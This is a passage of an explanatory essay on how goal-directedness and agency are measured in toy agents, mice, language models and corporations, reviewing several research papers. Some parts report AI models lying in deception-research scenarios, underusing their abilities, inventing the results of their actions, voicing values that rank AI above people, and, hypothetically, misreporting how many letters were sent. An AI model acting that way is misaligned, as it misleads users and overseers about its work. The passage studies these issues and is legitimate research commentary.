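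The result also depends heavily on which agents are in the mixture. In another trial, the triangle seems to head for the magenta balloon, then turns towards the green one. This path scores 64.5 for a device and 92.1 for an agent that must keep the same goal throughout, because much of the path is a mistake whichever balloon was the goal. On that comparison, the odds are about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device. But people often change their minds along the way, so Orseau and colleagues also tried agents that may switch goals, with a probability of switching that falls over time. Such an agent scores 30.3 on the same path, which makes the odds about 700 trillion to one that the triangle is an agent.

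Finally, they made the triangle move at random for 100 steps. The path's negative log likelihood is 141.64 as a device and 144.11 as an agent, which makes it 92% likely to be a device. A negative log likelihood is also a message length in different units, so the device description takes about 204 bits and the agent description about 208. Listing the 100 moves, with four possibilities for each, takes only 200 bits. Since neither description is shorter than the list, there is no real pattern here by Dennett's standard, and the 92% means only that the device description is slightly less bad than the agent description. If the comparison had included "it moves at random" as a third possibility, that description would have scored best.

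The list of goals also leaves out avoiding walls. Orseau and colleagues discuss a triangle that walks along the walls, and say one might be tempted to describe it as wanting to avoid them. They think it no longer seems purposeful once we see that the rule "turn right when there is a wall in front" explains everything it does. They may well be right, but the experiment didn't compare the two explanations, since the only goals in the mixture were the four balloons.

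In a more realistic case, someone has to decide how much weight to give each rule and each goal. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving more weight to those that a computer program can specify more briefly, and illustrate this with Dennett's own examples. A falling stone follows a curve, which we would still have to explain if we said that the stone wants to reach the ground, so the physical description is simpler. An ordinary thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" is about as short as "keep the temperature near the setting". For AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game go, they consider only the neural network that proposes moves, which doesn't search ahead. Describing this network as a device would take an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" is short.

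A sufficiently general rule for a device can include a small program that takes a goal and works out the best action. Any agent can then also be described as a device by adding that program, whose length is fixed, so the device description can never do much worse than the agent description. Orseau and colleagues propose closing this loophole by also penalizing calculation time, since working out the best action takes a lot of it. But if the penalty applies to devices and not to agents, everything may start to look like an agent, so they suggest giving complicated goals a lower weight to compensate. The result still depends on what the observer already knows, and they call it a subjective probability.

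### Reading a machine's states as beliefs

Other researchers have asked whether we can attribute goals and beliefs to a system without contradiction. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that we already know how a machine's internal state changes. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the decision-maker can't see everything that matters.) We can then treat each state as a belief, meaning a set of probabilities about something hidden, if the machine meets two conditions. Whenever an input arrives, the machine must move to the state that represents the probabilities given by Bayes' rule. Its output must also always be the best action, given those probabilities and some goal.

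In one worked example, a machine's internal state is a single number between 0 and 1. We can read this number as the machine's probability that some hidden thing is in condition 1 rather than condition 2. Each input changes the number exactly as Bayes' rule requires. The machine takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it isn't, which is the best policy for a certain table of rewards. The machine's beliefs have to be consistent, but they don't have to be true, and the hidden thing doesn't have to exist.

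This test is strict, because a creature that revises its beliefs only approximately correctly fails it. If we ignore internal states and look only at behaviour, the test becomes far too easy to pass. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that every system's behaviour can then be interpreted as optimal for some goal. If the system never acts at random, its behaviour can even be interpreted as the only optimal choice, by supposing it believes that doing anything else would make it fail forever. Even a lectern would count as an agent, since staying still can be interpreted as the best way to satisfy a desire to remain at the centre of the civilized world.

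McGregor and colleagues doubt that anyone would find such a belief useful for explaining a real agent, but their theory does not yet have a way to rank one reading above another. They regard their result as a challenge for tests like the one with the triangle. Orseau and colleagues can answer this challenge only through the weights they give to goals. A goal tailored to a single path takes a long time to describe, so it gets very little weight or isn't on the list at all.

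### Scoring the mouse and the cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It scores how well the hypothesis that a system is pursuing some goal predicts what the system does, compared with random guessing. To avoid goals invented to fit whatever a system does, MEG considers only goals about chosen features of the world, which need not include the system's own actions.

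Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a short corridor. There is cheese at one end, equally often on the left and on the right, and the mouse can tell which. Suppose that it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. To score it, we imagine a whole series of mice with every possible rate of success, from never getting the cheese to always getting it. Each imaginary mouse behaves as randomly as its rate of success allows, so that we assume nothing about it except how good it is at getting cheese. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) We then find the imaginary mouse that best predicts the real one:

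MEG = the maximum, over all imaginary mice q, of E [ Σ ( log q(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here s is what the mouse perceives, d is what it does, and n is the number of things it could have done. The probability that the imaginary mouse would do d when it perceives s is q(d | s). Σ sums over all the decisions in the task, and E averages over the real mouse's behaviour.

The best predictor of the mouse in the corridor is the imaginary mouse that also succeeds 80% of the time. Its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. A random guess between two directions gets log ½, or −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19, which is just over a quarter of the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores that maximum, 0.69, and a mouse that chooses at random scores 0.

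A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69, because it is no more likely to do that by chance than to always run towards it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that such scores can be given a minus sign. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, although it would under a simpler method they considered. The maximum score grows with the size of the task, so a mouse that made ten such choices in a row could score 6.9. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal over chance, so it has something in common with the triangle's odds. It is better to compare two animals on the same task, or at least to divide each score by the maximum for its task.

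Often nobody knows what the goal might be. The experimenter then chooses which features of the world the goal might concern, and a program searches for the goal that gives the highest score. The search may miss that goal, so the result is only a lower limit on the highest score. The experimenter doesn't have to wait for distant consequences, because a system that can affect next week only through the state of things tomorrow must seem at least as goal-directed about tomorrow as about next week.

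MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated grid with four rows and ten columns, a target in one corner, a cliff along the top edge, and a wind that sometimes blows the traveller towards the cliff. As the traveller made more of its moves at random, the score fell towards zero, as it should. They then enlarged the target from one square to as many as four along each edge and tested travellers that moved perfectly. The score for wanting to reach the target fell, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. But when the program searched for the goal itself instead of being given one, the score stayed high, because the traveller always went to the nearest part of the target and so its behaviour closely fit the narrower goal of reaching just those squares.

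The score depends heavily on the choice of features. If they include the system's own actions, anything that behaves predictably can get the maximum score, as we would expect from McGregor and colleagues' result. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very informative. If the experimenter leaves out the feature a system is pursuing, its score will be misleadingly low. The score also depends on where the system spends its time. Two systems that differ only in their first step may end up in different places and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues think that an experimenter might separate real goals from accidental ones by intervening and seeing which goals still predict the behaviour. Kenton and colleagues used interventions this way in *Discovering Agents*, although their method only sorts systems into agents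 and non-agents.

### No cheese, too many goals, and a second mouse

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Most of its objections are variations on the mouse example.

Rajcic and Søgaard first consider a maze without cheese. No route is better than another, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as a mouse wandering about. They say that, without a qualification, the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it can't influence. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that their score is zero whenever a system can't affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in such a maze, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. That is true, but MacDermott and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They say that a lack of evidence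 need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. The solution is to test the mouse in a maze that has cheese.

A stone that craves cheese but can't move also scores zero, as does a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it turns. If every choice leads to the same result, every imaginary mouse chooses at random, and the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that such technical problems "could easily be addressed". One way, which Everitt and colleagues have tried with language models, is to find out first what a system can do and then judge its efforts against that.

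Their objection about the granularity of goals is harder to answer. For any goal, we can add a condition and get a slightly different goal that predicts the same behaviour so far. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or something to eat, and it may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Even somebody who had been told that the traveller on the grid had a target four squares long would find that a narrower goal fitted as well or better.

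We can settle some of these questions by experiment. If we replace the cheese with bread and the mouse still comes running, it didn't want only cheese. Some finer distinctions will always remain untested, but this is equally true of people. The customer who asked for baked beans had no particular number of beans in mind, and we still say he was trying to get lunch. Someone who uses the measure only has to separate the goals that would lead to different behaviour in the situations she cares about. For example, if she wants to keep mice out of the larder, she doesn't need to know whether they prefer cheddar.

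Rajcic and Søgaard then add a second mouse, and each mouse decides where to go partly by watching the other. If mouse A moves away from the cheese, mouse B has to work out whether A is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. Each decision depends on the other, which creates a loop, and the diagrams that MacDermott and colleagues use cannot contain loops. Game theory has ways of handling this, but the work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Another approach is to give each mouse a model of the other's beliefs, which include beliefs about the first mouse's beliefs, and so on. People rarely go beyond two or three of these levels.

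If the mice take turns, or respond to each other's previous moves, the loop disappears, because each decision then depends only on earlier ones. As long as mouse B's habits stay fixed, an experimenter can treat it as part of A's surroundings and score A in the usual way. This doesn't work when B learns from A and changes its habits, as people and firms usually do. The objection shows that the calculation may be impractical, and that a mouse's score when alone may not apply when it is with others. But as Rajcic and Søgaard write, "absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence", and it doesn't show that there is nothing to measure.

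They also doubt that researchers can avoid these problems by looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. It did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode their goals directly, because very different sets of numbers can serve the same goal. The result is weaker than it looks. Those numbers completely determine what a network does, and anyone could find out which task it had learned by giving it a few examples, so the numbers did contain the information that the program failed to extract. This supports Friedman and Duede's argument that we need behaviour to interpret what is inside. Rajcic and Søgaard add that a goal may not be wholly inside the system. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be very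 good at finding cheese without representing cheese.

### Whether dependence on a model makes a measure arbitrary

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a system fits the model someone uses to describe it. They would accept scores as one tool among others, provided that people state their assumptions and use the scores in suitable settings, but they would prefer to study how systems behave in realistic simulations with many agents.

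Their premise is correct, and Orseau and MacDermott and their colleagues all accept some version of it. But a measure can depend on a choice without being arbitrary. A country's unemployment rate depends on whether statisticians count students who would take a job if offered one, but once they have settled on a definition, they can't choose the rate. In the same way, once somebody has fixed the four balloons, the rules for devices and the weights, it is a fact that the straight path favours the agent by about 940 to 1. Dung similarly takes his minimal kind of goal-directedness to be an objective pattern that an observer can pick out by using the intentional stance.

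Researchers may choose a model to suit the result after they have seen it. The triangle that seemed to change its mind was almost certainly a device or almost certainly an agent, depending on whether the agent models allowed switching. But the choice of model can itself be tested. The agent models without switching predicted the path far worse than the device models did, and the agent models with switching predicted it far better than either. A researcher who had compared all three from the start would have had no doubt. If researchers fix the models in advance and then score them on new behaviour, a model that suits only their preferences should do badly.

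This won't always single out one model, because two may predict equally well, as the two interpreters of Ella did. Rajcic and Søgaard think this is normal when people attribute goals. Such a tie leaves open what a system is aiming at, but it may still be clear how goal-directed the system is. MEG takes the highest score among the candidate goals, so a tie for the highest doesn't change the result. If "it wants cheese" and "it wants something yellow" predict a mouse's movements equally well, the mouse gets the same score on either hypothesis, and an experimenter can report that score without knowing which one is true.

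## How much agency AI systems have

It is often unclear what to measure when assessing an AI system's agency, whereas anyone measuring how strongly a mouse pursues cheese knows which thing is the mouse. Suppose a nervous tenant asks a chatbot to play a ruthless landlord so that she can practise negotiating her rent. The chatbot refuses her offers, invents a rival tenant and holds out for more money. Something seems to want a higher rent, but it isn't obvious what that something is.

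### Which thing is the candidate agent

One candidate for the agent is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer can run thousands of conversations at once from a single file of weights, and most have nothing to do with rent. In *What are large language models doing?*, the philosopher Keith Frankish (2024) pointed out that a model in the abstract can't cause anything, so he took the agent to be a particular copy running on a server. But a sleeping person has goals because of what she would do if awake, and weights might have goals in the same sense. To attribute a goal to them, we would have to find that nearly all the conversations run from them tend towards the same result, whatever the user asks for. The landlord's love of money fails this test, because the tenant could have asked for a generous landlord and got one.

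Another candidate for the agent is the single conversation, which may aim to give the tenant useful practice. Frankish thought there might be a case for treating each chat session as a short-lived agent. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) considers the same idea. On this view, if you ask a chatbot for a poem on Monday and start a new conversation to play chess on Tuesday, you deal with two agents, and the second wants to win the game but has no interest in poetry.

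The landlord character wants a higher rent in much the way Macbeth wants the crown, and we can predict its next line from that. But if the tenant types that she has had enough, the model stops playing the landlord and continues the conversation as a polite assistant. The assistant is arguably also a character, which developers train the model to play by default.

The answer changes again if the tenant connects the model to her e-mail, lets it keep notes between sessions and tells it to find her a cheaper flat. The goal is now written in the notes, so it would remain if she replaced the model, and an engineer who examined only the weights would not find it. The tenant could also set several copies to work, with one searching the adverts, another writing to landlords and another checking contracts. Together they might reliably find flats even if the copy that checks contracts has no information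 about the search. Whether such a group has a goal is much the same question as whether a firm has one.

Whether an AI has goals can depend on whether we mean the character, the conversation, the weights or the system as a whole. Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether the underlying model represents the world and whether the chatbot built on it acts. A goal that researchers find in one conversation may not belong to the weights. To show that it does, they would have to change the character, the instructions and the tools and find the same goal each time.

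### Believer, actor or player of a game

The most generous reading of a chatbot is that it has beliefs and desires much as people do. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence for one part of this, that language models represent the world. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a language model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello without describing the rules or the board. Using probes, the researchers could still tell from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they left out of the training all the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, the model played those games as well as the others, so it can't have been looking up stored games, as Block's machine would.

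A system can represent a board without wanting anything, though, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence about desires inconclusive. As evidence for desires, they cite coding agents that split a large job into parts, write the code, run tests and change the plan when something fails. It is natural to describe such an agent by what it believes about the code and what it is trying to achieve. But the user supplies the goal, and the agents they discuss start each session with no memory of the last. The behaviour also has several sources, including two kinds of training, the developer's standing instructions and the user's request, and it isn't clear which has priority.

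People also get many of their goals from others, and a system that forgets everything overnight can still pursue a goal all afternoon. Goldstein and Levinstein worry more about instability. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan and others have observed that a slight change in a question can make a language model behave very differently. If the model's aims depended on the phrasing, knowing them would hardly help predict what it does.

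One reply is that each session is a separate agent. This can be tested, because such an agent should at least keep the same aim when the wording changes within the session. If it didn't, there would be little reason to say that the chatbot has desires.

Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain the varied behaviour, and that the model sometimes says things it doesn't believe in order to achieve that goal. This suggestion is hard to refute unless someone specifies what pleasing the user involves, because nearly any answer would please someone. A useful version would predict, for example, that the model will praise an essay when the user claims to have written it and criticise the same essay when the user says a rival wrote it.

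Shanahan prefers to describe a chatbot as playing a role. This would explain its instability, because a new prompt can work like a new script. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a practical problem that role-playing creates for research on deception. Researchers who want examples of a model deceiving people often put it in a fictional scenario that encourages deception, because the model has rarely deceived anyone in its usual role as an assistant. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether the resulting lies are attempts to mislead somebody or whether the model is just acting the part.

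An actor who plays Macbeth doesn't want the king dead, and he stops acting like Macbeth when the play ends. A model might keep pursuing the same aim when its role changes. If it played a ruthless landlord, a generous landlord and a polite assistant, and all three steered a tenant towards the same letting agency although nobody had mentioned it, that goal would not belong to any one character. This would be strong evidence that the model does more than play roles. Role-play can also cause real harm, since a model playing a fraudster could transfer real money if it had access to a bank account.

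Frankish offers a third reading, on which a chatbot has millions of beliefs and only one basic desire. He adopted Dennett's view on purpose, to give language models the best chance of counting as agents. When he asked ChatGPT 3.5 about the novelist Balzac, it replied that Balzac married in Berdychiv in Ukraine. It also placed the bride there on the day, and told an imaginary fan called Sally to go there if she wanted to see where her favourite author was married. Frankish argued that nobody could have predicted all these answers without attributing to the model the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. (In another trial it said Paris.)

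Frankish then asked what the model wants. Dennett's recipe attributes to a system the desires it ought to have given its needs, and Frankish could see no need of the model's that would be met by informing or comforting anyone. A chess computer has no needs either, so he would attribute to it only a desire to play chess. Similarly, he suggested that a language model wants only to play the "chat game". The player receives some text and has to reply as a cooperative person would, with something truthful, relevant, clear and long enough. Users can change the rules, for example by asking for an answer in verse. On this view, when ChatGPT says that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, it is making a good move in the game and isn't trying to inform anyone.

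This reading is simpler because the one desire predicts as much of what the chatbot types as a long list of desires would. Frankish admitted that we might describe people the same way if we had only their words to go on. But people also act, and we need to attribute more desires to them to predict what they do. For example, someone who says she would love a cup of tea may get up and put the kettle on.

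Frankish's reliance on needs is questionable. Dennett also let the predictor attribute desires based on a system's purpose, such as a thermostat's desire for a warmer room. Part of a chatbot's purpose is to inform people, so a predictor could attribute that desire to it. Frankish could answer that doing so would not improve our predictions, and he may be right about systems that only produce text.

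His reading is less convincing for a system that books flights. He could say that the system is playing a booking game, but if it can win only by getting the passenger to Lisbon, wanting to play the game well is hard to distinguish from wanting to get her there.

### Why a chatbot is harder to read than a dog

Smith and colleagues, who also take Dennett's approach, use what they call the intentional triad of beliefs, desires and actions to explain the difficulty. If we know two of them, we can often work out the third. Dogs are fairly easy to read because we have a good idea of what animals want, which is mostly to eat, escape, fight or mate. When a dog jumps up at the kitchen counter, we assume it wants food and conclude that it thinks there is some on the counter.

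We don't know what a chatbot believes or wants. Training rewards it for reducing its error, but that doesn't show that it wants to. Smith and colleagues compare the claim that it does to the claim that every animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness. Natural selection favoured animals with high fitness, but a hungry dog isn't thinking about fitness.

A chatbot also does almost nothing except speak. If a man says he isn't hungry and then eats everything in the fridge, we judge by his actions that he was hungry. If a chatbot contradicts itself, we have only two statements, and no action to help us choose between them.

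When behaviour has more than one explanation, the usual remedy is to change the circumstances and see what happens. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. It may be trying to deceive its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If the dog keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical, the second explanation is probably right. Researchers can also change a chatbot's prompt, but the results are harder to interpret. Suppose we tell a model in its prompt that the year is 1950, and it replies that nobody has walked on the Moon. It may have accepted the date, or it may be playing along with a story. In a different setting, the prompt might also have given it a reason to mislead us.

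Chatbots are easier to study than dogs in other respects. Researchers can run the same test a thousand times from the same starting point, which nobody can do with an animal, and they can record everything that happens inside the model. But they still need the chatbot's behaviour to interpret those recordings, as Friedman and Duede argued, and a chatbot's behaviour is mostly talk.

### Whether models use the abilities they have

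One way around the problem is to give the model a goal and see how hard it works for it. A bad result doesn't show that the model isn't trying, since it may lack the skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compared what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its relevant abilities:

Goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

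Here R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of choosing at random, and R* is the expected result if the model fully used its abilities. A model that fully uses its abilities scores 1, even if those abilities are weak, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It had three, four or five blocks to choose from, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but the measurements were typically off by about a tenth, so averaging several gave a better estimate.

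To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues separately had the model find the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. Two random blocks total 15 centimetres on average. If the simulated builder averaged 17 and the model averaged 16.5, the model would have gained 1.5 centimetres over random choice compared with the builder's 2, for a score of 0.75.

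The other tasks involved dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the hardest task, the model had to measure the blocks, plan the towers and build them. One action in five went wrong at random, and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted the work.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to the then-new Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls were small enough to be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements of a block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but went ahead with a poor tower without doing so.

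Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what it could do.

These results could mean that the models were only weakly committed to the goal, or that they lacked the skill to know when to measure again in a longer task. Everitt and colleagues checked the logs for this lack of skill and found that the models nearly always had the right idea of how to proceed. The models may also have been pursuing another goal. Developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. Everitt and colleagues compare this to an animal saving its energy. A low score therefore shows that a model isn't putting all its ability into the goal in the prompt, but the model may have other goals that the test doesn't measure.

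The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model. But every task used blocks, and the models are now old. Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these were hard to score systematically because they often made up the results of their actions instead of waiting for them.

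### Whether models have consistent preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for goals that nobody had put in the prompt. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models and asked each model which outcome it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

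If someone with a consistent ranking prefers a parrot to a bicycle and the bicycle to a hat, she should also prefer the parrot to the hat. If she prefers the hat to the parrot, her preferences are circular. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three. Mazeika and colleagues found them in less than 1% of sets for the largest language models, and more capable models generally had fewer. They also gave every outcome a numerical score, with some random variation, and measured coherence by how well the scores predicted the models' choices. They concluded that language models have developed value systems "in a meaningful sense", including some that put AI systems above people.

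A model's choices may depend on how the question is asked. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and pooled the answers. This prevents a habit of choosing "A" from looking like a preference, but it can also hide unstable answers. The results are therefore better evidence about a model's average choices than about what it will choose on a given occasion. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) describes a way to check whether wording affects the choices by rewording the options, for example by changing how they present a treatment programme that saves 100 people.

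Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found that models were inconsistent even when the wording and the order stayed the same. They tested seven open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B. The models had to say which of two jokes was funnier, which of two American cities was larger, which of two isotopes had the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit.

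The test assumes that a chooser has one ranking and that chance affects every item equally. If such a chooser picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. All seven models broke this rule too often for chance to explain. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

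Chawla and colleagues think a model may combine several rankings, each consistent in itself, in what they call a "parliament of thoughts". A committee's majority preferences can form a cycle even when each member's ranking is consistent. If three members rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. A model that learned from millions of writers might behave like such a committee, and a single answer would show the user only one of its rankings. That would make it hard to attribute one set of desires to the weights.

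But several rankings need not mean several sets of values. OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations were best explained by nearly five rankings, twice as many as for its answers about whom to sacrifice. There is only one correct ranking of cities by population, and it has nothing to do with values. The model may have had several rough ways of guessing. Chawla and colleagues say that models behave as if they had several rankings, but make no claim about the mechanism.

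The two studies also conflict less than they seem to. Mazeika and colleagues let chance affect some outcomes more than others, which can break the 80% rule even when there is only one ranking. This can't explain a full circle like the one with the athlete, but Mazeika and colleagues found more circles in less capable models, and the models Chawla and colleagues tested were fairly small.

Models are also inconsistent when they judge what somebody else wants. If a model estimates that a person would pay $80 for one jacket and $50 for another, it should also estimate that she would pay $30 to exchange the second for the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, measured how far such answers depart from a single set of values and concluded that no single set can faithfully summarise them. This is a problem for anyone who relies on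 a model to shop for them, but it isn't evidence about the model's own desires.

Even perfectly consistent choices might not express desires. If someone always says she would rather be fit than rich but never exercises, we begin to doubt her. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested seven models, including Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, for this kind of mismatch. They first had each model choose between outcomes such as saving the lives of people from different countries. A single ranking predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for checking, so these models were quite consistent.

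Zhou and Ackerman then told the models that they were in a writing competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome it had ranked high and once for one it had ranked low. The tasks were writing an essay, summarizing a grant proposal, reporting on a technical failure and translating a text. Other language models judged the two versions without knowing about the prizes.

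The version written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Even the prospect of saving a thousand lives didn't produce better work than no prize. Adding a plea to work hard made the models' entry win 76.8% of the time, so they could have done better. When the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, the work got worse.

Frankish's reading fits these results well. A player of the chat game gives a sensible answer when asked which outcome is better and tries harder when asked to, but it has no reason to care about the prize.

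Someone who thinks the models have desires can use the triad to argue that a model may want to save a thousand lives but not believe that a sponsor will save them because of its essay. The effect of the harmful prizes shows that the models noticed the prize, but developers may have trained them to resist anything that looks harmful, whether or not they believe the offer. A better test would give the model good reason to think that its work makes a difference.

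There is also some evidence that models' preferences guide other kinds of choices. Zhou and Ackerman mention a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted which charities they recommended and which requests they refused, but did not reliably predict how well they did a task. Zhou and Ackerman's own result may not hold for the most advanced models, which they could not afford to test.

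### Systems that act over many steps

A system that acts for a long time gives us more evidence about its agency. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a 2025 OpenAI model, find its way to a target square on a grid with walls. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. It chose the best available step 97.3% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15 by 15 grids. It did about as well when they rotated the grid, mirrored it or swapped the start and the target, which suggests that it was heading for the target and not repeating a familiar path. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and got through every time.

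Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the now useless key. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three out of four of its suboptimal steps were towards the key. They suspect the model learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. If so, the key is less like a second goal than like the office Dung's commuter drives to on a Sunday. One could test whether the model had a mistaken belief or a habit by telling it plainly that the key opens nothing, since a mistaken belief should then go away but a habit would probably persist.

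They also asked whether the model's mistakes came from false beliefs about the grid. They trained a probe to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity, and it got about 70% of the squares right. On average, 57.9% of the steps that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed map. The model may still have been trying to reach its goal when it took those steps, like someone who takes a wrong turn because his map is out of date.

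The evidence for this is suggestive but weak. The model can take only four possible steps, so some of its mistakes will look sensible on a blurred map by chance. Overall, the model's steps also fitted the real grid better than they fitted the reconstructed map. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activity in a single layer at the places where the probe read it, the model's choices didn't change, so the probe may have found information that the model doesn't use in that form.

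Tool use extends the same approach to real tasks and adds the action missing from a chatbot's triad. If the tenant's flat-hunting system says it has written to ten landlords but her outbox shows three letters, we can compare what it did with what it said. Tool use also gives an experimenter something other than text to score, which MacDermott and colleagues thought their measure needed. The experimenter can take one property website offline and see whether the system finds another. A task with many steps has many such obstacles, and a system that keeps getting round them is hard to predict except by its goal.

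Tools also increase how much agency a system has. On Dung's five dimensions, a system that sends e-mails and signs up for viewings has some efficacy, and a search that lasts for weeks gives it room to plan. But tools don't necessarily make it better at acting for reasons, and on Barandiaran and Almendros's account it would still have nothing at stake.

Smith and colleagues recommend studying systems that act, but warn that real tasks allow more explanations of what a system does. A system that writes to landlords every morning may be trying to find a tenant a flat, or may only be following a routine of writing letters. The tenant can test this by telling it she has found somewhere to live. If its goal was to find her a flat, it should stop writing and cancel the viewings. If it was only following a routine, it would carry on. She could also give the system's notes to a different model. If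 the new model takes up the search where the old one left off, the goal was in the notes rather than in the old model's weights.

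## How much agency corporations have

A company can pursue a goal for longer than any employee stays, because new managers take over their predecessors' budgets, contracts and plans. The tenant's search could continue in a similar way once a new model had read the old one's notes. It is therefore natural to say that the goal belongs to the company itself. But a company acts only through people, who already have beliefs and desires. Perhaps we could say everything worth saying about the company by describing those people and the rules they follow.

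The best-known defence of corporate agency is Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011), which argues that companies, churches and states can be agents over and above their members. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarises their view that something is an agent if and only if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process these states and act on them.

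In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) compared group agents with AI systems and concluded that living tissue, electronics or an organised set of people could all meet these conditions. In a firm, the sales forecast that every department uses for planning might serve as a belief and the profit target as a desire. The firm would have the capacity to act if its staff cut prices whenever the forecast fell short of the target.

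### Three judges and a contract

Counting members' opinions, the simplest way to find out what a group believes, can go wrong even when each member's opinions are consistent. Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant must pay damages. He is legally liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Was there a contract? | Did he break it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
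| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three judges think that there was a contract, and two think that the defendant broke it, but two also reject the conclusion that he is liable. The majority's answers are therefore inconsistent, even though each judge's own answers are consistent. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. It can arise in any group that votes on connected questions, such as a board of directors or a panel of experts.

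*Redundant Group Agency* describes several ways the court can resolve the inconsistency. It can vote only on the first two questions and draw the conclusion from the results, so that the defendant is liable although most of the judges think he isn't. Or it can vote only on liability and find him not liable. It must then give up one of its answers about the contract, and the votes don't show which one, which leaves the court without settled reasons for its decision. The judges can also discuss the inconsistent result and change their votes until the answers agree.

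If the court votes on the premises, its view on liability does not depend only on the judges' views on liability. Suppose that in the next case Judge A answers yes to all three questions and the other two judges answer no to all three. Each judge has the same opinion on liability as before. But the majority now rejects both premises, so the court finds this defendant not liable, although it found the previous one liable.

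Other rules avoid the inconsistency but have other drawbacks. If Judge A decides everything, the court is always consistent, but its opinions are just hers. If every answer has to be unanimous, the court has no opinion on any of the three questions in the first case. List and Pettit concluded that if a group wants to answer connected questions consistently and give all its members a say, it must sometimes hold a view that most of them reject. They took this as evidence that the group has a mind of its own.

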